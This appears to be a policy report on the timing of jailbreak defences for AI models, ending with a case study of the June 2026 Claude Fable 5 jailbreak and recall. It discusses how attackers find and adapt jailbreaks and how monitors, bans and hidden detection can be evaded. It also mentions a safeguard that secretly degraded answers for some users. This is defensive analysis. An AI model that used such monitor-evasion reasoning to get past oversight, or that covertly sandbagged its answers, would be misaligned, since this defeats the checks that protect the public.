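Early vaccination has another advantage that a jailbreak defence usually lacks, which is that preventing one case also prevents the chain of infections it would have started. In Gandon and colleagues' standard settings, each infected person passes the original strain to about five others if nobody is immune, so the third round of infections from a single case would contain about 125 people.

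A successful jailbreak doesn't normally create more attackers. If a fraudster uses one to write convincing emails, his victims lose money, but they don't become fraudsters. Blocking him in January prevents the harm he would have done that month but has little effect on how many people attack in June.

An early block would work more like a vaccine, however, if attackers advertised their successes. Suppose that every ten people who use a jailbreak successfully show off the results and attract two more each month. A hundred users would become nearly 900 in a year. Blocking the jailbreak early would slow this growth, because people would have less to show off and fewer newcomers would join. The case for early deployment is therefore stronger for a jailbreak spreading through public forums than for one that a few professionals use quietly.

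### Mutations do not plan

Pathogens mutate whether or not anybody has been vaccinated, so holding back a vaccine allows more infections in which an escape variant can arise. Attackers with a working jailbreak, however, have little reason to look for another, so withholding a defence may delay their search. In this respect, the case for waiting is stronger for jailbreaks than for vaccines.

People can also make several changes at once. Day and colleagues cite research suggesting that measles virus would need at least five new mutations in one protein to escape the vaccine, a combination extremely unlikely to arise by chance. An attacker can change five parts of a prompt in one attempt, after reading about how each works. Adding more targets to a defence therefore probably protects less against people than against viruses, though it still makes an attacker's search longer.

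Unlike a virus, an attacker can decide that the effort is no longer worthwhile, which gives developers a way to reduce attack prevalence that health authorities don't have.

### Bans, identity checks and prices

*Vaccines Alone Cannot Slow the Evolution of SARS-CoV-2*, a simulation study, found that reducing transmission by means other than vaccination can also slow the appearance of variants that evade immunity. Even vaccinating everyone several times a year was not enough if transmission stayed high. A developer can likewise combine a narrow defence with measures aimed at the people behind the attacks.

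In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed such measures in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. He assumed that models would remain as easy to jailbreak as they were then. A developer would remove dangerous biology from its general model and offer a separate model that retained it to people who need it. These users would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and might pay five times the normal price. Several AI monitors would check each exchange, and human experts would review the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone caught attempting a jailbreak and report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

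The monitors would not need to be very reliable if building a weapon took many queries. If they have a 5 per cent chance of catching each query, they have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching the person at least once in 100 queries (1 − 0.95^100), but only a 40 per cent chance in ten. These figures also assume that the chance of catching each query is independent of the others, whereas someone who finds a way past all the monitors may be able to use it every time.

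The risk also depends on how many people try. If 200 people tried, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one completed all 100 queries undetected. Greenblatt proposes setting a limit in advance, such as three open FBI investigations. Beyond that limit, the developer would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to someone looking for a bypass. In the password game, attackers needed an average of 87 attempts to get past the strongest defence. If each attempt carried a 5 per cent risk of a ban, an attacker would have about a 1 per cent chance of completing 87 attempts on one account, compared with about a 50 per cent chance of completing 14. Bans therefore slow the search for bypasses much more when the defence is already strong.

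Bans are much less effective if attackers can open new accounts freely. An attacker who needs 87 attempts would lose about four accounts on average, which would be a nuisance but would hardly deter them. With identity checks, the attacker would also lose an identity with each ban. Greenblatt acknowledges that bans may not work well without such checks, and that the checks may not be possible on a developer's main service, where he expects most attempts at cybercrime.

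Developers now ban accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Some of this sixteen-fold rise within a year may come from counting more kinds of violation. The 2025 edition mentions only the usage policy, while the July 2026 edition also mentions the terms of service and the rules on where people may use Claude.

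The totals also count accounts rather than people. If one person opens and loses ten accounts, the total rises by ten, but attack prevalence may not fall. The share of banned users who come back would be a much better measure of whether bans work.

Developers try to detect banned users who return, but they can miss even very dangerous ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whom its systems had flagged for misuse, but did not refer her to the police. Police allege that she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. OpenAI has a system for detecting repeat offenders, but it discovered her second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. It promised to strengthen that system in a letter to a Canadian minister. OpenAI banned her for violating its policy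 on violent activities, not for jailbreaking, but a banned jailbreaker could return in the same way.

Bans, checks and higher prices deter people only if they make an attack cost more than it is worth. Suppose a bypass is worth $500 to a fraudster, and he expects to lose four accounts while looking for it. If a new account costs $20, he expects to lose $80 and will carry on. If each account requires a stolen identity costing $200, he expects to lose $800 and will probably stop. A curious person might give up when asked for a passport, while a government agency could easily afford the accounts. The attackers who remain are therefore likely to be the most capable, so a large fall in attempts may bring a much smaller fall in *b*.

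### Where blocked attackers go

Attackers who stop trying on one model may have moved to another. Suppose the four-fifths who left in the earlier example all switched to a rival's model that served them just as well. The developer would still record about 38 units of harm prevented on its own service. But the defence would spare the public only 5.7 units, which is less than the 8.7 units that deploying today prevents in the base example, where nobody leaves.

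The benefit would be larger if the rival's model were less capable or harder to jailbreak. Open models are a particular problem because people can run them on their own computers, where no developer can ban them. Greenblatt says his proposal does nothing about them. Because attackers can switch models, a developer also can't judge deterrence from its own figures alone. If attacks on its model fall by 80 per cent while attacks on similar models rise, many of the attackers have probably switched.

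Other attackers stay with the same model and switch techniques. Defenders against biological weapons face the same problem, since an enemy who knows that soldiers are vaccinated against anthrax can use something else. An attacker who downloads jailbreaks from a website can switch in minutes. One who has spent months learning a technique may prefer to modify it, which produces a variant that resists the defence.

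Blocking the easier jailbreaks could lead attackers to one that the developer cannot block. Suppose an attacker would have chosen at random among ten jailbreaks, only one of them unblockable. Deploying defences against the other nine raises the chance that he uses the unblockable one from 10 to 100 per cent, if he keeps trying. This would matter if he would otherwise have waited and then been stopped by a saved defence. But until the developer deploys those defences, all ten jailbreaks work, so he succeeds whichever he picks. Some attackers will also give up when nine jailbreaks fail, especially if finding the tenth takes skill.

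Vaccines that cover only some types of a pathogen have had varied results. An early pneumococcal vaccine targeted seven of more than 90 known types. Day and colleagues report that other types often replaced those seven completely, so as many people carried the bacterium as before, but it caused less disease. After vaccination against human papillomavirus, by contrast, the untargeted types did not become more common and total infections fell. As with the pneumococcal vaccine, the public could be better off even if attackers switched entirely to other jailbreaks, provided the replacements were less reliable or gave less useful answers. If the replacements worked just as well and were just as easy to find, the defence would achieve very little whenever the developer deployed it.

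## Replacing defences quickly, or hiding them

The fourth premise of the case for waiting is that a developer cannot easily replace a defence once attackers have bypassed it. A developer that can, like the defender in *When to Reset Your Keys*, has little reason to hold back its current defence.

A replacement that fully takes over from the first defence brings forward *T*, the month when the first defence stops mattering. In the worked example, with no decay in storage, the timing formula gives the best time to deploy as 5.0 months before *T*. So if such a replacement will be in service within five months, the developer should deploy the first defence today.

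If the replacement arrives later, in month 7, deploying the first defence today prevents 5.8 units of harm before then. The replacement prevents another 14.6 in the last five months, for a total of 20.4. Delaying the first defence by two months would prevent only 0.4 units more. With a new defence every three months, the developer would prevent 28.3 of the year's 40 units, about twice as much as one perfectly timed defence can.

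These figures assume that every replacement starts at full strength. Attackers who have just beaten one defence may need less time to beat the next, especially if the developer has only patched the old one.

### How fast a replacement can come

According to AI Frontiers, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Learning about it may take longer than fixing it, particularly if the people using it keep quiet.

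In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt suggests automating much of the work with a system that reads jailbreaking forums, tests the latest reported techniques and generates new training data for the classifiers. After a human approved the change, the developer could apply it to live models immediately and search recent traffic for similar requests. The developer would have to guard against people who post false reports to corrupt the training data.

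When a developer replaces a defence quickly, the new one may go unchecked. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in April 2026, UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then quickly made several updates to its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final set-up held because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

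### A defender who only reacts

Security experts often advise organisations to look for weaknesses before attackers do, and look down on those that just respond to the latest attack. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues asked how much worse a defender does by only reacting.

They represent a computer system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. Some of the places an attacker can reach carry a reward. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the steps, and spending *d* on a step makes the attacker pay *d*/*m* to take it, where *m* measures how exposed the step is. The game then repeats:

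1. The defender divides the budget.
2. The attacker, who can see how the defender divided it, picks a route.
3. The defender finds out which route the attacker took.
4. The attacker pays the cost of the route and collects the rewards along it.

Barth and colleagues measure success by the attacker's return on attack, which is the total reward divided by the total cost. They chose this measure because they expect an attacker with a poor return to switch to another target or to legitimate business.

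The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system and spends nothing until the first attack. After *t* attacks, it assigns a weight of *k*^(*n*/*m*) to each step that attackers have used, where *n* is the number of times they have used it, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. The factor *k* is 1 + √(2 ln *N*/(*t* + 1)), where *N* is the number of steps seen so far. Suppose attackers have used one of two equally exposed steps (*m* = 1) six times and the other four times. Then *k* is about 1.36, and the first step gets about 65 per cent of the budget. As attacks accumulate, *k* falls towards 1, so each new attack shifts the budget less.

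The reactive defender is compared with a planner who knows the whole system in advance but must choose one fixed division of the budget. Barth and colleagues prove that, for any α above zero, the attacker's return against the reactive defender is eventually at most 1 + α times the return against the best such plan, though this can take a great many attacks. They also set a limit on the attacker's extra profit per attack. With 100 equally exposed steps, the limit is about 21 per cent of the defender's budget after 100 attacks and 5 per cent after 1,000.

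The reactive defender can even do better than a planner who lacks information. If there are ten identical doors with all the money behind one, a planner who doesn't know which one has to guard all ten equally. The attacker's return is then ten times what it would be if the planner had spent the whole budget on the right door. The reactive defender learns which door matters by seeing where the attacker goes. An AI developer likewise cannot know in advance which jailbreaks people will use, and blocking ones that nobody uses spends money and causes false alarms with no benefit.

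This supports reacting quickly as a general policy, but it is weaker evidence about a narrow defence. Barth and colleagues chose not to model individual patches. Their defender reallocates staff and money, and each extra bit of spending makes an attack slightly more expensive, whereas a patch's effect on a technique is closer to all or nothing. Their attackers also see the whole defence from the start, and spending never loses its effect through use. The model therefore has no equivalent of this report's *b*, so the proof cannot settle whether deploying a particular block will wear it out before it is needed.

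### Attacks with no next round

The result depends on two conditions. The defender must be able to move its effort freely, and no single attack can be catastrophic.

AI developers meet the first condition fairly well with classifiers, but less well with safety training of the model itself. They also have to limit how many innocent requests they block. Every new block stops some innocent requests, so a developer that keeps adding blocks and never retires old ones will eventually reach that limit.

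Whether the second condition holds depends on the kind of misuse. Barth and colleagues give the theft of credit card numbers as an example of a loss that an organisation regrets but survives. Jailbreaks used for spam and ordinary fraud are similar, since the developer can lose many rounds and still learn from them. But a single jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill a great many people, and no later adjustment would make up for that. Barth and colleagues also warn that reacting works badly against catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned.

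Cybercrime is somewhere in between. Greenblatt estimated that a developer trying to keep damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 cybercrime queries, whereas a few hundred queries could be too many for biological weapons. But he made that estimate in January 2024, assuming that AI would mainly make hackers' labour cheaper. A model that can carry out a serious attack on a hospital or power grid by itself would break the condition in far fewer queries. A commenter on his post made a similar point about models with superhuman skill in dangerous fields, where a handful of answers might be enough.

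Premise 4 is therefore most convincing for catastrophic misuse, because a replacement defence built after the first successful attack would come too late. Withholding a defence is also most dangerous in this case, because that first attack may use the jailbreak that the developer has left open. Saving a defence for catastrophic misuse makes sense only if the developer can be confident of switching it on before the first attempt. Until models can help cause a catastrophe, a developer can still let some attacks succeed and learn from them.

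### Have repeated repairs made models harder to break?

Replacing defences quickly would achieve little if every repair sent attackers to another technique of the same difficulty. Davies, who tests frontier models at UK AISI, gives evidence that some models have become much harder to break. His team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later. The attack on the first model was already public, however, so the ten minutes don't include the work of finding it. The team had still broken every model it had tested.

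Davies attributes the gain to deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. In a competition his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. The gain also varies by type of request and by company. One model took about five hours to break on the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break.

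*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record from one company, Anthropic. Paid testers attacked four successive classifier systems, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

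| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| The same, with a check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

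Four of the jailbreaks against the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail, and they took 27 hours to find on average. Only one jailbreak did this with the second system, and it took 100 hours to find. The paid testers found none for the third, but experts working outside the bounty programme succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together provide firmer evidence, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in nearly a million queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed, so better classifiers may not explain all of the fall.

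Even a successful attack may make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two attacks of the kind that had beaten the oldest system. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. A defence that forces attackers to use such methods therefore leaves them with a worse assistant. But the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

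The defences also became cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the first generation, published in 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. The new system adds about 1 per cent. This matters for premise 4, because a developer can more easily afford to replace a defence that costs little to run. The second generation was published about a year after the first. A redesign that holds up against whole classes of attack takes much longer than a new block for one technique, which may take days.

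Later cases were less encouraging. In February 2026, UK AISI developed a stronger automated method of finding jailbreaks, and CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find again. The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 followed in April, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest. When UK AISI tested Fable 5 before the June episode, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own.

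The 1,700-hour and six-hour results aren't directly comparable, because the testers, their tools and the safeguards they attacked were different. Anthropic's testers were attacking safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, while the GPT-5.5 result concerned cyber requests, where developers find it harder to separate legitimate work from misuse. Still, the results fit Davies's warning that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders have made progress.

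According to a post on ICLR Blogposts, systems are indeed becoming more robust in practice, but most of the progress has come from closed systems with many components, and the problem of stopping the most determined attackers is still unsolved. Most of the evidence for improvement concerns investment in whole systems of this kind. Beyond the two rounds of attacker-and-defender training described earlier, there is much less evidence that a series of narrow patches produces the same improvement.

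### Early deployment as practice

A developer that deploys narrow defences early gets practice at replacing them. Its staff learn to notice a bypass, reproduce it, build a new block, check it for false alarms and release it. They also learn who the attackers are, how persistent they are and what they try next, which would supply some of the missing evidence about *b*.

The practice could help a lot when the stakes are higher. Suppose that during a dangerous period attackers bypass each new defence after 30 days on average. A developer that takes three weeks to replace a defence would be exposed for about 41 per cent of the time (21 days in every 51). One that had learned to replace it in three days would be exposed for about 9 per cent.

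A developer can learn some of this without a public deployment. Anthropic found the weaknesses that led it to redesign its classifiers through its own further testing. It also ran the new system on real Claude traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system judges requests without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. A developer can therefore measure false alarms while a defence is still in reserve, and can pay testers to attack it. But it cannot find out how ordinary attackers will respond, because they have not yet encountered the defence.

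People disagree about how much effort jailbreaks deserve at present. In an online discussion of Anthropic's classifiers, Ted Sanders, then at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to switch off a feature for programmers that jailbreakers were known to exploit. He wrote that OpenAI had already done so, even though customers liked the feature, and that he hoped all the major companies would follow. Someone on Anthropic's side replied in defence of keeping it, because the company believed its classifiers could withstand that kind of attack.

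In another reply, a commenter objected that the measure's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. The commenter thought AI companies should generally not prioritise robustness to jailbreaks over other concerns, except as practice for future problems, and that switching off one feature would be poor practice. But the commenter accepted that robustness would probably be needed once models became somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons.

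This argument has some merit, but it is about whether to build a defence, not whether to deploy one that already exists. Seven hours spent on a jailbreak is a minor delay for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, so a modest gain in robustness may not prevent much serious harm. Engineers who work on jailbreaks are also unavailable for other safety work. Once the defence exists, though, most of that work is done, and the main drawbacks of deploying it are false alarms, upkeep and the loss of effectiveness that premise 1 predicts.

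The exception for practice also favours defences that the developer will keep studying and updating. By blocking a technique, watching how people get round it and retraining the classifier, the developer practises what it will have to do later. It learns very little from a one-off change that nobody studies afterwards. If a developer deploys early for practice, it should record when each bypass appears, how it was found if that is known, and how long the replacement took.

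### Detecting now and acting later

A hidden defence flags requests that use the known technique while the model answers as before. Later the developer bans the accounts involved, as Valve does with players who cheat, or starts blocking the technique openly, perhaps when it releases a more capable model.

If the developer lets a jailbreak keep working and waits to ban the accounts that use it, attackers have little reason to look for another, and those who do experiment learn less from each attempt. An attacker who tries 20 alterations a day and is refused each time learns something from every refusal. If the only response is a ban two weeks later, he has made 280 attempts and doesn't know which of them led to it. The developer can make the cause even harder to identify by banning many accounts on the same day, regardless of when it flagged each one.

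Hidden use also lets the developer check whether the defence is still valuable. If the technique accounts for half as many flagged requests in June as in February, attackers are probably switching to other techniques, and a block saved for December may stop few attacks.

In the worked example, suppose that delayed bans prevent 40 per cent of the harm from the technique, and that hidden use doesn't weaken the defence. A developer who uses it secretly for seven months and then openly prevents 20.1 units of harm. Leaving it unused until month 7 prevents 14.6, and using it openly from today prevents 8.7. But bans give attackers a clue. If they gradually work out what is happening, so that the defence loses half its value for each year of hidden use, the total falls from 20.1 to 14.1, which is slightly worse than leaving the defence unused until month 7.

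### How long the response can wait

The 40 per cent is a guess, and it depends heavily on how much an attacker can do before being banned. A cheater who plays an online game for another two weeks spoils some matches. But a fraudster with a working jailbreak may find new victims every day, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

When an attacker wants help with a weapon, a delay in banning them can remove the protection altogether. In Greenblatt's example, an attacker needs 100 queries, each with a 5 per cent chance of detection, and only 0.6 per cent of attackers finish if the ban is immediate. If attackers make ten queries a day, about 1 per cent finish with a one-day delay. With a week's delay, about 21 per cent finish, because they only have to get through the first 30 queries undetected. With a ten-day delay, they all finish.

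So a developer should not conceal its response to the most dangerous requests for long, if at all. Greenblatt suggests pausing accounts with many suspicious queries while human experts review them. He also considers refusing moderately suspicious queries or sending them to a weaker model that could not help much. He notes that attackers could then experiment against the system, unless the developer detected this and banned them. Each of these measures reduces the harm during the delay but reveals some of what the developer is concealing.

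A short delay helps innocent users in one way, by leaving time to check whether a flag is correct. At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05 per cent, a million requests would produce 500 flags. If ten of those requests were real attacks, at least 490 of the flags would be mistakes. Users can rephrase a request that is wrongly blocked, but if they are wrongly banned they lose their account and may not know why. A developer who relies on bans instead of blocks therefore needs stronger evidence about each person, for example by waiting for several flags on the same account.

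### Testing a defence that nobody knows about

Outside testers cannot attack a defence they don't know exists. The evidence for Anthropic's newest classifiers comes from people who knew they were up against one and spent a long time trying to beat it. Without this kind of testing, a hidden defence may have an obvious hole that the developer might not discover until it starts to rely on the defence.

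Greenblatt proposes a test that keeps some details secret. Several teams of experts in biology and language models would learn the general design of the safeguards but not necessarily how the developer had implemented them. They could build a copy from open models to practise on. The safeguards would pass if no team could complete a moderate number of dangerous queries, such as 50, without a very high probability of being caught.

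Each additional tester increases the chance that someone reveals the secret. If 50 testers each have a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. Using fewer testers reduces this risk but makes the developer more likely to miss a weakness.

Barth and colleagues assume that attackers know everything about the defence, following the old rule in computer security that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. They also observe that real attackers often know less, and so waste effort on well-defended targets. A developer can similarly build a defence that remains effective even if attackers learn how it works, and treat any extra protection from concealment as a bonus.

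Concealment also misleads people who don't intend to attack. An outside researcher who tries the known jailbreak will find that it works, and may reasonably report that the model is unprotected. The developer could explain the arrangement in confidence to a government tester such as UK AISI, but customers and the public still couldn't judge how safe the model is. The developer can reduce this problem by openly blocking the most dangerous requests and using hidden detection only for the rest, so that outsiders can at least test the safeguards that matter most.

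## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of one reported jailbreak, and by 1 July Anthropic had built a narrow defence against that jailbreak and put the model back into service. The episode is a well-documented case of a developer deploying a block for one known technique, and the following months provide some evidence about how long such a block stays useful. It cannot show what waiting would have achieved, because Anthropic had no finished defence to hold back when the report arrived.

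### From release to recall

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains that without its safeguards, Fable 5 would have the hacking abilities that led Anthropic to keep the original Mythos from the public in April. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports the company's claims that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

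Under one safeguard, Fable 5 would secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be developing a rival language model. Critics objected that this would interfere with academic research and make the model hard to trust, and Anthropic dropped the concealment the day after launch. The blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard: visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

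This is close to the reasoning behind premise 1, and it comes from a developer describing its own product. It also shows that users may have little patience with hidden defences. However, secretly giving people worse answers is more objectionable than secretly detecting attacks and banning the attackers later, so a different kind of hidden defence might have survived.

Researchers at Amazon wrote the report that led to the recall. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials soon after the researchers broke the safeguards. President Trump then approved restrictions. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could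 not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

CNAS says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the government had never used such powers against an AI model before. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

The timing model described earlier leaves out the loss from a forced suspension, which stops all legitimate use along with the attacks. Like the person who reported the jailbreak, a government may not be able to tell whether a developer is holding back a defence or doing nothing. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of forcing a suspension in each month that a reported jailbreak stays open. Over a seven-month wait, the chance of a suspension is then about 30 per cent (1 − 0.95^7).

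### Two accounts of how serious it was

According to Anthropic, the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked only routine defensive work.

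The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and responded by restricting a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly also broken the safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks.

Anthropic had a strong interest in its own account because it had lost the use of its flagship product and wanted the order lifted. It also ran the comparisons itself. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, gave that account some outside support, though Anthropic had shared the Amazon paper she reviewed. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tested the technique only on known vulnerabilities and on code in which they had planted flaws. She called the order an overreaction. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,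 a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, so these outputs gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It doesn't show what the technique could have achieved on harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model is better than the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of that additional ability, but a test on known and planted flaws was unlikely to reveal it. An official who had only days to decide and knew that the public and restricted versions shared an underlying model had some reason for caution. The public evidence still fits Anthropic's account better, though most of it came through Anthropic.

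### What the new classifier stopped and what it cost

Anthropic, working with the government, trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the little information that may still get through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

A classifier aimed at a behaviour should catch more variants of a jailbreak than one aimed at particular wording, but it will also catch more innocent requests that resemble the behaviour. Programmers routinely look for faults in code, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Moussouris had predicted this, saying that nobody could stop the technique from working without making models less effective at finding bugs and testing patches.

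False alarms are a drawback of early deployment even if attackers never adapt, because they start on the day of deployment and continue whether or not anybody is attacking. In the earlier worked example, harm starts at one unit a month and doubles every four months. If the defence never weakens, in use or in storage, and causes no false alarms, the developer should deploy it today and prevent all 40 units of the year's harm.

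But if false alarms do the equivalent of two units of harm each month, the defence does more harm than good until month 4, when the harm it prevents reaches two units a month. Deploying in month 4 gives a net benefit of 18.6 units over the year, compared with 16.4 for deploying today. If the developer could make the classifier more accurate, so that false alarms did only 0.8 units of harm a month, it should deploy today, for a net benefit of 30.8. Here, improving the classifier raises the net benefit far more than choosing the right month does.

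It makes sense to count false alarms in the same units as attacks because some of the damage is the same. If a classifier stops a programmer from finding a security flaw, attackers can still exploit it. The AI developer can also lose customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening.

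### How a wide safety margin limits a narrow jailbreak

Many of Fable 5's false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as creating ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
- benign uses, such as debugging

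The classifiers are meant to block requests in the first two categories. They also block some requests from the other two, in case something dangerous is among them, and these extra blocked requests are the safety margin. At launch, filters elsewhere in the model could be just as strict. A journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model.

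Suppose every request has a danger score from 0 to 100, and serious harm begins at 80. If a classifier blocks everything above 75, a jailbreak that raises that limit by 15 points lets through requests scoring up to 90. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, the same jailbreak lets through requests scoring only up to 65, so the attacker gets past the classifier but obtains nothing very harmful. But ordinary users then have every innocent request that scores between 50 and 80 blocked.

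Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind. Blocking such a jailbreak prevents little harm, so it may never be worth the extra false alarms. A wide margin also lets the developer see which techniques get partway through and prepare defences before anyone gets a dangerous request through.

The margin is much less useful against a universal jailbreak, which can get the model to answer even the most dangerous requests. Requests are also hard to rank on a single scale of danger. In Anthropic's scheme, finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it and low-risk if they could. A classifier cannot determine this from the wording of the request, and the rating changes as rivals release better models.

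### Two schemes for grading jailbreaks

Anthropic published its draft severity framework in early July. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others, but they may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

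*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

CNAS had proposed four axes in June for the US government to use, three of which closely match Anthropic's. The last column of the table shows what a high score on each axis would imply for timing.

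| What assessors judge | Anthropic | CNAS | Implication of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks | Each month of waiting allows serious harm |
| How many tasks the technique works on | Breadth | Universality | One block prevents many kinds of harm, which justifies more false alarms |
| How little work an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | – | Unskilled people can attack now, and few of them could repair a blocked technique |
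| Whether it works in a single exchange or throughout a long task | – | Depth | The model can do more of the attack itself, so waiting is more dangerous |
| How many people can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Many people may already be attacking, so a block helps immediately |

Low discoverability is the best reason either scheme gives for waiting to deploy a defence. In Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted person is keeping it confidential. A defence against a technique nobody else knows would stop no attacks for now but would still cause false alarms. But one leak can raise the score from zero to the maximum in a day, so a developer that waits would need to have the defence ready and watch for leaks.

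Capability gain can fall as well as rise. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that lets a model find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. So for any fixed ability, the harm a defence can prevent shrinks as other tools gain the same ability, which is the opposite of premise 3. Harm grows only if the jailbreak keeps working on newer, more capable models, and the saved defence has to work on those models too to prevent that harm.

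Severity alone doesn't determine the best date to deploy the defence. If a jailbreak did ten times as much harm in every month, the harm and the benefit of waiting would both be ten times as large, so the timing formula would give the same date. Severity matters more once false alarms are included. In the example where false alarms cause a loss of two units a month, doubling the jailbreak's harm moves the best date from month 4 to today.

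### What the schemes say about responding

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, which rules out holding a defence back. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels at all hours. But Anthropic's example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, so the promised response could come after the damage has begun. Anthropic sets no timetable for less severe jailbreaks, so it remains free to wait before deploying defences against them.

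CNAS wants the government to respond faster and more forcefully when the risk is higher. Its options range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities and cutting off public access.

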